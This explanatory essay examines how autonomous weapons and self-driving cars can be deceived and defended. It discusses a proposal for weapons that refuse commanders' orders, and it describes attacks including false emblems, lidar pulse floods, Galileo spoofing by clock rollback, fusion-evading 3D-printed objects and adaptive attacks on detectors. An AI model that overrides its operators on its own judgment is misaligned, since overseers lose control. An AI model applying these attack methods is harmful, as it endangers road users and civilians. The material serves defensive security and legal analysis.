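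Galliott and Scholz were also too confident that adversarial patterns would fail. They found it hard to imagine a pattern that would defeat a detector at every realistic distance, angle and light level, but an attacker needs only one that works while the weapon is approaching. They based their view on the 2017 stop-sign tests by Lu and colleagues, which later attacks soon made out of date.

They discuss damage to the weapon as well as deception. They argue that a target that fires at the weapon's seeker in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so it does not matter if the MinAI software stops working. That holds for an isolated target, but if an air-defence battery beside a hospital blinds the seeker, the weapon can no longer detect the hospital's emblem.

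### When is deceiving a machine an attack?

Besides making a weapon hold its fire, an enemy can trick it into firing at somebody else. In Kwik's example, an insurgent group hands out patterned bags at a market, and the bags cause an army's automatic turret to shoot villagers. This raises the legal question of who is responsible for the harm, because the army owns the turret but the insurgents chose the bags.

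Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Handing out a bag is not itself violent, but lawyers who study cyber operations increasingly judge those operations by their effects, and Kwik applies the same reasoning to patterns and tampered training data. Under this reasoning, a deception is an attack by the deceiver if they intend violence or could reasonably foresee it.

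| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|
| Hit its owner's forces | Yes |
| Hit civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on anything except the deceiver's forces | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Become less accurate in general | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Hold its fire | No, unless serious interference with military operations counts as an attack |

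A deceiver who launches an attack must, like any other attacker, verify that whatever the weapon will hit is a lawful target, take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, and refrain if the expected harm to them is excessive. This might mean showing the pattern only when few civilians are nearby.

If the deception is not an attack, the deceiver has fewer duties, but must still distinguish civilians from combatants, take constant care to spare civilians, and protect those under their control. The main difference is that the proportionality rule, which requires weighing the expected civilian harm against the military gain, does not apply.

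In both cases, the weapon's owner must still monitor the weapon, intervene if it unexpectedly endangers civilians, and make it resistant to deception. Kwik limits this responsibility to deceptions the owner could foresee and identify.

Experts disagree about whether someone who deceives a weapon takes on the attacker's duties if they foresee, but do not intend, that it will fire indiscriminately. The *Oslo Manual* (2020), a non-binding guide by an international group of experts, suggests that those duties stay with the weapon's owner. The lawyer William Boothby similarly distinguishes taking control of a weapon from a "parry", which only deflects its violence from the intended target.

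Kwik would transfer the duties to the deceiver, because the owner often cannot detect an adversarial pattern before the weapon reacts to it. This would protect civilians better at the moment of danger, since only the deceiver knows what is about to happen. But it depends on what the deceiver could foresee, and someone who tampers with training data months before a battle may have no idea where the weapon will be.

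Under Kwik's analysis, making a MinAI weapon hold its fire would not normally count as an attack, and it usually puts few civilians at risk. There could be an exception if the failsafe procedure sent the missile into a village and the deceiver knew it would. Kwik does not discuss this case, but the deceiver would be an attacker under the same test of foreseeable harm.

False emblems can also do harm over time. If they became common, planners might dismiss emblems more readily or switch the software off, and real hospitals would lose the protection it gives them. That harm is probably too remote to make the soldier who painted the truck an attacker, but it is a good reason for Article 38 to forbid false emblems even when nobody dies.

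### Later versions and real systems

By 2021, Scholz and new co-authors, including Devitt, had conceded part of the objection by accepting that the software will sometimes call off a lawful strike. They say natural errors should be infrequent but give no error rate. For deliberate triggering, they call for new legal restrictions related to perfidy. Scholz's 2018 answer had relied partly on existing law. The change is sensible, given how much Articles 37 and 38 leave uncovered.

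In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard go further than either version. They argue that the duty to take precautions will require future commanders to use machines that can refuse orders, and ultimately to respect the refusals. Their machine would continuously reassess proportionality and look for human motives such as revenge, so it resembles Arkin's governor more than MinAI. They compare it to an anti-stall system that corrects a pilot's error, but note that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max in 2019. That system had acted on false sensor readings, and a weapon that treated a false emblem as real would fail in much the same way.

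The closest real system is Athena AI, an Australian product. According to *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), Athena AI's developers have built on Galliott and Scholz's ideas since the project began in 2018. The system looks for signs of surrender, non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of injury. Lawyers, ethicists and other specialists helped produce its 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months.

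Athena alerts an operator that a person or object is off limits, and the operator decides whether to abort the strike. The company calls this "on-the-loop decision support", meaning that people supervise the system and can intervene (Athena AI, 2023). This arrangement is harder to exploit with a crude fake, because the operator can overrule an alert about a red cross on a truck that is firing rockets. But it also lets a careless operator ignore a genuine emblem, and it needs a working link to the weapon if the alert comes after launch.

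An alert also helps only if people act on it. In 2024, researchers in Canberra showed participants simulated battlefield scenes, with or without labels from Athena, and asked them whether to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labels had no significant effect on these choices, at least in straightforward situations where participants trusted what they saw. The crews that attacked hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen had misunderstood what they were attacking, so we can infer little from this result about such cases, where an alert would matter most.

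This work contains no report of a weapon in service that aborts a strike when it detects an emblem, or of an enemy deceiving one. Armies may have such weapons and keep them secret. Without public field evidence, nobody outside those armies can compare the number of hospitals MinAI would save with the number of ammunition trucks that would escape.

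## Which defences keep a machine's picture of the world accurate?

Better perception helps against false signals and misrecognition, but not when someone uses a traffic cone or a false red cross to exploit a cautious rule. A sensor can reject counterfeit signals, and software can compare readings from several sensors or check whether a scene is physically possible. Developers can also make the recognition model harder to fool.

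### Secret codes in laser pulses

A lidar that fires at random moments prevents most attackers from making it detect a car that isn't there, because they cannot predict when the next pulse will come. Fingerprinting adds a code to the pulses. The lidar sends them in pairs, varies the gap within each pair at random, and accepts an echo only if it has the same gap. If the gap is 300 nanoseconds for one measurement and 480 for the next, an attacker who prepares a pair in advance has to guess the gap.

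A flood of pulses can get past this code because some of its pulses will have the right gap by chance. Suppose the attacker sends *f* randomly timed pulses per second, the lidar listens for a time *W*, and it tolerates an error of *τ* in the gap. About *fW* false pulses arrive while the lidar is listening, and each has a chance of about 2*τf* that another pulse follows it at the right moment. The expected number of accidental matches is

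2*τWf*².

If a lidar listens for one microsecond, enough for a range of 150 metres, with a tolerance of 10 nanoseconds, a million pulses per second produce 0.02 matches per measurement and ten million produce 2. Matches rise a hundredfold when the pulse rate rises tenfold, which helps to explain why a faster flood of pulses defeated fingerprinted lidars in 2025.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, add a second secret, the relative strength of the two pulses. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio survives the journey. If the lidar sends a pair with gap Δ*t* and strength ratio *r*, it accepts a returning pair with gap Δ*t*′ and ratio *r*′ only when

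|Δ*t*′ − Δ*t*| ≤ *τ* and |*r*′ − *r*| ≤ *ε*.

If one accidental match in ten also has the right ratio, the 2 false matches in the example fall to 0.2.

The team aimed a flood at a prototype lidar with a pedestrian 40 metres away. Every measurement failed without the code, while 73 per cent succeeded with it. This is an early result, because the researchers scanned the scene indoors at two laser strengths and applied the check to recorded data. Their chip has not yet authenticated pulse pairs in real time, and they tested only the original flood, not the faster one.

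The remaining 27 per cent illustrates a limit of any such code, which lets the lidar reject a false pulse but can't recover a real echo that false pulses have masked. Strong light can also saturate the receiver, which makes the strength ratio unreliable. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* tries to recover the scene from the raw signal, because the lidar's points are close to random noise when false pulses flood the sensor.

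An attacker who relays a lidar's coded pulses copies the code too, and can still add false objects farther away than the relay. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes an earlier design that varied the laser light using an encryption circuit. The design's inventors claimed that an attacker could shorten a measured distance by at most 30 centimetres, equivalent to a head start of two nanoseconds.

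### Satellite messages that a forger cannot sign in time

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, now authenticates its messages through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). A satellite uses a secret key to compute a short code from its navigation data. It broadcasts the data and code first and the key later. The receiver stores the message until the key arrives, then repeats the calculation to check the code. A forger can learn the key at the same time, but by then the receiver no longer accepts new messages that use it.

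The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine. Galileo generates its keys in a chain, with

*K*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ),

where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A receiver that trusts an old key can apply *H* to a new one and check that the result matches. Nobody can work backwards from the old key to the next one.

OSNMA authenticates the contents of a satellite's navigation message but not its time of arrival. The message gives the satellite's position, but the receiver uses the signal's arrival time to estimate its distance from the satellite. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a different delay for each satellite. The messages still pass authentication, but the receiver miscalculates its own position.

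The receiver's clock is another weakness. If an attacker sets it back far enough, the receiver treats keys that Galileo has already published as still secret, so the attacker can use them to sign forged data. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes how an attacker could do this for a chosen place and time and forge consistent signals on two frequencies. A receiver therefore needs a clock that the satellite signal alone cannot reset.

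Galileo began public tests of OSNMA in November 2021 and declared it operational on July 24, 2025, according to EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations*. OSNMA lets a receiver identify data that Galileo did not sign, but the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges that it neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph (the device that records driving times) with OSNMA.

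The planned Signal Authentication Service should close part of the gap by authenticating the distance measurement as well as the message. It will use a separate Galileo signal, E6-C, so only receivers that support that signal will benefit.

### When sensors disagree

Laser pulses can create a ghost car in the lidar data while the camera still shows an empty road. Software can detect this conflict if it identifies objects in each sensor's data separately and then tries to match them, an approach Khan and colleagues call late fusion. In early fusion, the software merges the sensors' data before it identifies any objects, so it may never have two separate results to compare.

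A car with both a camera and a lidar needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool each sensor half the time, independently. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker can fake an obstacle 75 per cent of the time but hide a real one only 25 per cent of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, these figures are reversed. Real systems weigh the evidence more finely, but they still face a trade-off between collisions and needless stops.

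Attackers can also exploit the way a system weighs its sources. Positioning software commonly weights each source by the inverse square of its expected error. If the expected error is 0.1 metres for lidar and 1 metre for satellites, the satellites get about 1 per cent of the weight, and a false satellite position 10 metres to one side moves the estimate by about 10 centimetres. If the lidar's expected error rises to 1 metre, the same false position moves the estimate by 5 metres. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that exploits moments when satellite data can override better sources. According to Zhang and colleagues, this was enough to take a car off the road even though it combined data from several sources.

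Delaying one sensor's data can also undermine fusion. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar stream in recorded driving data by one second, a widely used fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The lidar data was real, but it no longer matched the camera images.

### An object hidden from both camera and lidar

Sensor fusion protects a car only if an attacker can't fool all the sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged the assumption that attackers can't do this. An object's shape affects both the light that reaches a camera and the laser points that return to a lidar, so the team used an optimisation method to adjust the shapes of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until neither detector reported them. They then 3D-printed the results.

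The method succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against fusion software from open-source driving systems. In simulation, the car hit the object every time. The researchers also recorded printed objects with real sensors, but didn't send a self-driving car towards one on a public road. To design the shapes, they needed detailed knowledge of the detectors, which an outsider would not have for a commercial robotaxi.

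Radar does not prevent every attack. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 attack in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once. They also describe "frustum attacks", which alter only the lidar data. A camera gives the direction of a car more precisely than its distance, so a box around the car in the image corresponds to a region of space that widens with distance. An attacker can add false lidar points elsewhere in that region, and they still seem consistent with the camera image.

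In a survey published in April 2026, Khan and colleagues found that only seven of the 48 studies they reviewed examined attacks on sensor fusion. They conclude that researchers often assume fusion is secure because it uses redundant sensors. After demonstrating an attack on one sensor, many researchers recommend adding others without testing whether this would stop the attack.

Their experiment is weaker evidence for this conclusion. They pasted a pedestrian into a camera image and added matching lidar points, and the software, PointPillars, reported the fake pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car. But elsewhere in the paper they describe PointPillars as a lidar detector, so the camera image may have contributed little. A real attacker would also have to synchronise two devices to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds and get infrared light through the camera's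 filter.

### Checks against physics, maps and time

A false object may break a physical rule even when no other sensor contradicts it. Early ghost cars consisted of relatively few lidar points, and many laser beams passed through the supposed car to the road behind. Sun and colleagues reported in their 2020 study of lidar spoofing that checking for this kind of inconsistency cut the attacks' average success rate from about 80 to 5.5 per cent. Later equipment could inject thousands of points, enough to fill in much of the car, so the 5.5 per cent figure does not apply to newer attacks.

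A solid object also casts a shadow in lidar data, because no beam reaches the road behind it. For a lidar at height *h* and an object of height *H* at distance *d*, the shadow on flat ground extends to

*dh*/(*h* − *H*),

provided the lidar is higher than the object. With a lidar 1.9 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres high and 10 metres away should hide the road behind it to a distance of 47.5 metres. If lidar points appear on that stretch of road, the car is probably a ghost. An attacker could try to remove those points as well, but would then have to control a much larger part of the view.

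Hiding an object can leave the opposite clue, a gap where the lidar measures neither the object nor the road behind it. This clue is less reliable, because wet or very dark surfaces can cause gaps too.

Nassi and colleagues proposed similar checks for phantom images that cameras pick up. Their software examines whether an object's surroundings, surface, brightness and depth are plausible. The depth check, like lidar, is less useful against a false sign on a real billboard.

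Motion gives the car another test. If an object's last three positions are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, measured at intervals of Δ*t*, its acceleration is about

(*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁)/Δ*t*².

At ten measurements per second, a ghost that jumps one metre from its expected position appears to accelerate at 100 metres per second squared, which no car can do. But an ordinary measurement error of 10 centimetres looks like an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, about as hard as emergency braking. A check for impossible acceleration therefore needs a high threshold or several measurements, and an attacker who moves the ghost smoothly can stay below the threshold.

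A stored map can reveal that a stop sign is missing, just as a car's memory of a sign defeats attacks that hide it only briefly. Zhang and colleagues consider a hidden sign likely to cause a traffic violation only if the car has no map data to contradict the camera. A map helps less against a false sign, because roadworks bring real signs that no map includes. Some cars build part of their map as they drive, and the survey cites an attack that corrupted such a map with a single roadside torch or printed patch.

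### Training a model on attacks

Developers can expose a model to adversarial examples before an attacker does. In adversarial training, a program searches for the small change that most confuses the model on each training image, then adjusts the model to label the changed image correctly. If *θ* stands for the model's parameters, training looks for the *θ* that minimises

average over images (*x*, *y*) of max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*).

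Here *y* is the correct label, *L* measures the model's error, and *ε* is the largest change allowed.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each brightness value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Under attack, an ordinary model's accuracy fell from 95.2 to 3.5 per cent, while the adversarially trained model's fell from 87.3 to 45.8 per cent. By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had raised accuracy under attack to about 74 per cent, with a similar limit on changes.

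Adversarial training makes attacks harder, but the model still makes many errors even on a simple task and often becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs. The training also prepares the model for a particular kind of change, so a model trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail when someone covers a few pixels with a bright sticker. Tsai and colleagues add that adversarial training and certified defences often require too much computation for real-time driving.

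### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

A certified defence is backed by a proof rather than a test score. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) designed *PatchCleanser* to defend against an attacker who can put any pattern in one patch, up to a stated size, anywhere in an image. It applies masks, which are blank rectangles arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

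Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit". In the first round, PatchCleanser applies each mask separately and records the label. Most masks leave the patch visible, so the classifier outputs "speed limit". The mask that covers the patch produces "stop sign". If all the masks had produced the same label, PatchCleanser would have accepted that label and stopped.

A majority vote would choose the wrong label here, so PatchCleanser also tests the minority labels. In the second round, it keeps the mask that produced "stop sign" and adds every other mask in turn. The patch stays covered throughout, so the classifier should keep predicting "stop sign". If it does, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it rejects the label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

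The proof requires the classifier to label the patch-free image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks. In the first round, a mask that covers the patch therefore produces the correct label, so if all the masks produce the same label, that label must be correct.

If the first-round labels disagree, PatchCleanser rejects any wrong minority label in the second round, because one of the second masks is *m*, which covers the patch, and the condition then guarantees the correct label. It accepts a correct minority label, because *m* keeps the patch covered and every second mask gives the same label. If the correct label was in the majority, PatchCleanser rejects every minority label and returns the majority label.

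The certificate therefore guarantees the correct label for a particular image, whatever pattern the attacker chooses and wherever they put it, even if they know exactly how the defence works. It does not cover images that fail the condition, patches larger than the masks allow, or changes outside the patch. Researchers also can't certify a photograph taken on the road, because checking the condition requires the correct label and the image without the patch. They measure how often the guarantee holds on test images for which they have both.

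On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 per cent of unaltered images correctly. For 62.1 per cent of all the images, its label was proven to stay correct under attack with a square patch covering 2 per cent of the pixels. It may also label some of the others correctly under attack, but this is not guaranteed.

Masking takes a lot of computation. With 36 masks, the classifier must run 36 times on each image even when all the predictions agree, and each mask that gives a different prediction can add almost as many runs again. A single camera at ten frames per second would need at least 360 runs per second. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that strong patch defences usually need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. The fastest version of its own defence runs nearly as fast as an undefended model,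 with accuracy and certified accuracy 16 to 23 percentage points higher than earlier defences of similar speed. It offers less protection than the slower versions.

These guarantees only partly apply to road signs. The posters that fooled stop-sign detectors covered the entire sign, so any mask that removed the pattern would remove the sign too. The stickers formed several patches, which the basic certificate doesn't cover. A car also needs a detector rather than a classifier. *ObjectSeeker* (2023) extends masking to detectors, but it certifies protection only against attacks that hide objects, not those that create false ones.

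### Why the attacker must know the defence

A defence without a proof can look strong because nobody has tried to defeat it. Suppose a check gives each image a suspicion score *A*, and raises the alarm when the score is too high. An attacker who knows this can search for a change *δ* that minimises

*J*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*′) + *μA*(*x* + *δ*),

where *J* measures how far the model is from the wrong label *y*′ and *μ* sets the importance of avoiding the alarm. Old attacks, which ignored *A*, say little about how the check would perform against this one.

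Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making it hard to calculate which changes to an image would fool the model. This hinders the usual method of attack but leaves the model's weakness in place. The researchers got around it, defeating six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 more defences, although most of the designers had tried to test against attackers who knew the defence.

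Lidar fingerprinting likewise failed once researchers designed a flood to defeat it. Tests of a defence should assume that the attacker knows the method but not its secrets. Nonaka and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker knows how the lidar checks pulses but not which gap and strength ratio it will use next.

### From a fooled detector to a different journey

Even a fair test of a detector may be a poor guide to how the vehicle will behave. In a survey that first appeared in September 2025, Zhang and colleagues trace each published attack from the sensor to its physical effect and ask what has to be true at every step. A false object may have to be close enough to matter, accurate enough to deceive the next component, and persistent enough that the tracking stage doesn't discard it.

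Details of the driving software can keep an attack from causing a failure. Apollo uses a learned path predictor only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes, so an attack on the predictor may have no effect on an ordinary street. Apollo also smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, which removes some brief errors.

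A small error in one part of the software can also cause errors in others. When the researchers shifted a car's estimated position by less than a metre, every other vehicle appeared displaced. In one example, the software correctly detected and tracked a nearby vehicle but predicted that it would accelerate towards the car. The experiment used recorded data, so it does not show whether the car would have braked.

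Defences need the same scrutiny, because protecting 73 per cent of lidar points does not mean detecting 73 per cent of pedestrians. Depending on the detector, the surviving points may be enough to identify every pedestrian, or may lack the few points that matter. A defence may also prevent a crash after the detector fails, if a later check rejects the resulting path. Zhang and colleagues warn that these late checks work best against large or persistent errors and can miss subtle ones.

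### An alarm that stops the car

An attack detector also needs a safe response, because some of its alarms will be false. Tsai and colleagues compare the vehicle's behaviour with a model of normal driving and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches subtle attacks but causes more false alarms. If a car performs ten checks per second and one in a million produces a false alarm, the car will raise a false alarm about every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would raise about 36 an hour.

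If every alarm stops the car, an attacker can stop it by shining a light at a camera or flooding a lidar until the software correctly reports an attack, without having to fake a convincing object or hide a pedestrian. The better the detector is at noticing interference, the more reliably this works. Interference that might have made the car act wrongly instead makes it stop when it should keep driving.

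Tsai and colleagues instead transfer control to a trusted backup module so that the vehicle can keep working. They tested their detection methods on a small experimental car, against attacks that blinded its depth camera or tampered with its perception software. A backup helps against tampering if its own software is intact, but to help against blinding it also needs information from a sensor that the attacker has not blinded.

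### What the vehicle rules require

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, covers the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems from design to disposal. It requires a manufacturer to identify threats, judge how feasible each attack is and how much harm it could do, and decide how to treat the risk. The manufacturer can accept a risk instead of reducing it if it documents the reasons. The standard prescribes no particular technology, so a manufacturer can comply without using coded lidar pulses or certified defences against adversarial patches.

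In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, the law requires authorities to check, before approving a new type of vehicle, that the manufacturer has a system for managing cyber risks and has applied it to that vehicle. The manufacturer must also monitor for attacks after sale and report to the authority at least once a year. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't use this approval system, so robotaxis there don't need this approval to operate.

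The regulation lists false satellite messages among its example threats and calls for vehicles to verify the messages they receive. It is less clear whether it covers doctored signs, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a stop sign doesn't touch any component of the car. A regulator could reasonably argue that the sticker attacks the car's camera software, but the wording is ambiguous.

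ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI, choose suitable training and test data, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It mainly covers inadequate performance and malfunctions, whether or not anyone caused them. Like the other two documents, it sets no minimum detection rate for a pedestrian whom an attacker is trying to hide.

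## How can a cautious rule be made harder to exploit without making it dangerous?

A robotaxi should stop for a road crew's cones but not for a prankster's. A weapon should spare a hospital but not an ammunition truck with a red cross painted on it. When a system can't tell a genuine cue from a fake, its designers have to choose whether to risk obeying a fake one or ignoring a genuine one.

### When withholding is the better choice

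Suppose a system perceives a cue that normally makes it hold back. Let *p* be the probability that the cue is genuine, *H* the harm if the system acts despite a genuine cue, and *M* the loss if it holds back for a false one. Acting has an expected cost of *pH*, and withholding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*M*. As in the earlier comparison of collisions with needless stops, the system should withhold when

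*p* > *M*/(*H* + *M*).

If *H* is ten times *M*, the system should withhold whenever *p* is above 9 per cent. If *H* is three times *M*, the threshold is 25 per cent.

The value of *p* depends on how people behave as well as on how good the sensors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are protected, and the system detects the cue in 95 per cent of the protected cases and, by mistake, in 1 per cent of the others. It then makes 95 genuine detections and 9 false ones, so *p* is 95/104, or about 0.91, and the system should withhold at either threshold.

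Now suppose that adversaries fake the cue in half of the 900 unprotected cases and that the fakes always work. The system still makes 95 genuine detections, but it also makes 450 faked ones and an average of 4.5 accidental ones, so *p* falls to about 0.17 even though the sensors are as accurate as before.

With *H* = 10*M*, the system should still withhold, and all 450 fakes succeed. With *H* = 3*M*, it should ignore the cue and act, which endangers the 95 genuine cases it used to spare. The table gives the total loss over the 1,000 cases, including the five protected cases where the system misses the cue.

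| Situation | Withhold on the cue | Ignore the cue |
|---|---|---|
| No faking, *H* = 10*M* | 59*M* | 1,000*M* |
| No faking, *H* = 3*M* | 24*M* | 300*M* |
| Half faked, *H* = 10*M* | 505*M* | 1,000*M* |
| Half faked, *H* = 3*M* | 470*M* | 300*M* |

Faking harms the people the rule protects. When *H* = 3*M*, the system stops responding to the cue once adversaries fake it in about 31 per cent of the unprotected cases. The fakers then gain nothing, and the protected people lose almost all their protection. Adversaries would do better as a group to stay below that figure, but no single faker has much reason to hold back.

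When *H* = 10*M*, the switch never happens, because *p* would be 9.5 per cent even if every unprotected case carried a fake, just above the threshold of 9.1 per cent. The protected people stay safe as long as the designers follow the calculation, but an operator who loses 450 cases in every thousand may be tempted to turn the rule off.

### Why a vehicle that always yields gets stuck

A robot can get stuck among people who mean it no harm. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem, in which a crowd becomes so complex that the robot's planner rejects every way forward. One cause is uncertainty about where each person will go. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that cautious predictions for all the people nearby can together rule out every path.

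Better prediction alone will not solve this, because even a robot that knew each person's path exactly could freeze if its software did not model how people and robots make room for each other. In a narrow corridor, for example, someone walking towards the robot may step aside if it keeps moving, but a robot that treats the person's path as fixed will wait.

Later researchers also use the name for cases where people obstruct a robot because they know it will stop. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, warn that a vehicle that always yields would make no progress in a busy area if every pedestrian took advantage of it. The cooperation that would free the robot in the corridor doesn't help against someone who has decided not to cooperate.

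*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this behaviour with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A pedestrian and a driver play a similar game at a crossing without traffic lights. Human drivers usually stop, but a pedestrian can't be certain that a particular driver will. Pedestrians know that a cautious autonomous vehicle will stop, so they can cross in front of it with impunity.

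In an article for planners, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050 for this reason. But according to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, under the same model autonomous vehicles might also encourage cities to build neighbourhoods around pedestrians, even as their disadvantage in traffic slows their adoption. Delaying the passenger shortens the pedestrian's wait, so the size of *M* depends partly on who ought to have priority on the street.

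The argument depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that they may hesitate as long as human-driven and autonomous cars look alike. This gives current robotaxis little protection because their sensors and company markings make them easy to recognise.

### How much of a threat would deter people?

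Suppose a pedestrian gains *T* by crossing ahead of a vehicle and loses *C* if it hits them. If the vehicle fails to yield with probability *q*, the expected gain from crossing is

(1 − *q*)*T* − *qC*.

Suppose a pedestrian who steps in front of a vehicle has a chance *q* of being hit because it doesn't yield. Crossing safely saves the pedestrian *T* seconds, and they would give up *C* seconds to avoid being hit. A pedestrian who weighs the odds will wait when *q* is greater than *T*/(*T* + *C*). A vehicle that always yields has a *q* of zero, so it deters nobody. If crossing saves ten seconds and the pedestrian would give up a million seconds to avoid being hit, a chance of about one in 100,000 is enough to make them wait.

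A real approach lasts several seconds, and both sides can change their minds. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled this as a series of turns, which they called Sequential Chicken. The model divides each path into squares. On every turn, the vehicle and the pedestrian choose at the same moment whether to advance one square or two. If the vehicle starts the turn *y* squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian *x* squares from it, their choices lead to one of four positions:

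| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle slow | *y* − 1, *x* − 1 | *y* − 1, *x* − 2 |
| Vehicle fast | *y* − 2, *x* − 1 | *y* − 2, *x* − 2 |

A program solves the game backwards, starting with positions at the crossing point, where the outcome is already settled. It uses the values of those positions to work out the best choices one turn earlier, then the turn before that. At each position it looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own.

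When the two sides are evenly placed, each should choose at random whether to yield, with a probability of yielding that rises towards one half as they get closer. If only one yields, the other goes first. The chance that neither yields can be tiny, but it is never zero in the model. Fox and colleagues concluded that some risk of collision is unavoidable in optimal play when position is the only signal of intent.

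A company can't reasonably program its cars to run into people, however rarely. The threat of being hit would keep careful adults on the pavement, so the victims would mostly be people such as a child chasing a ball or someone who hadn't noticed the car. If a million people a year stepped out anyway, and the cars were programmed to hit one in 100,000, about ten people would be hit. The company would have chosen those collisions in advance, whereas a human driver who hits a pedestrian has usually made a mistake.

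Researchers have therefore looked for milder penalties. One early suggestion was to fit vehicles with small water pistols. A more serious proposal is for the vehicle to enter people's personal space, coming close enough to make them uncomfortable without touching them. Camara and Fox (2020) developed a way to estimate this discomfort at different distances, using records of encounters between pedestrians and human drivers. A vehicle could use these estimates to decide how close to come.

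Discomfort is a weaker deterrent than the formula for collisions implies, because a pedestrian who feels uncomfortable still gets across. If crossing saves *T* seconds and the discomfort is as bad as losing *c* seconds and occurs with probability *q*, the expected gain is *T* − *qc*, so the pedestrian waits only when *q* is greater than *T*/*c*. Discomfort as bad as losing three seconds cannot deter someone who saves ten. It could deter someone who saves two seconds only if the vehicle caused it more than two-thirds of the time. The vehicle would also frighten people who had a right to cross, and a planned near miss leaves less room for a perception error.

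### Do people take advantage of cautious vehicles?

There is some evidence that pedestrians exploit vehicles that yield to them, though little of it comes from controlled tests. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model as evidence that pedestrians may exploit a yielding vehicle once they understand it. The video is the most direct evidence of the three, because the model's result follows from its assumptions and people may not do what they say in a questionnaire. Camara and Fox also say that trials of autonomous minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, exposed the drawbacks of such caution.

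Human drivers also exploit the caution of autonomous vehicles. Wan and colleagues cite reports from Waymo, Volvo and Uber that drivers had "bullied" their vehicles. One Waymo car had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of how cautiously it drove.

Researchers tested Sequential Chicken first as a board game in a laboratory, then with people walking over a physical version of the board, and then in virtual reality. From the choices players made in each setting, they estimated how much players cared about avoiding a collision compared with saving time. Players consistently put less weight on avoiding a collision than one would expect on a real road, perhaps because nobody could get hurt.

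Soni and Fox (2026) carried out the first test with a real vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. They asked 27 people to cross its path 20 times each. The vehicle, a small open-source car called OpenPodcar2, estimated when it and the pedestrian would reach the point where their paths met. If the times were close enough for a collision, it played Sequential Chicken, choosing every half-second whether to keep its speed or halve it.

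Safety rules made the encounters very artificial. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, far below walking pace. To slow the pedestrians by a similar amount, the researchers made them put one foot on every tile. Throughout, a person in the vehicle held down a switch that cut the power to the motors when released.

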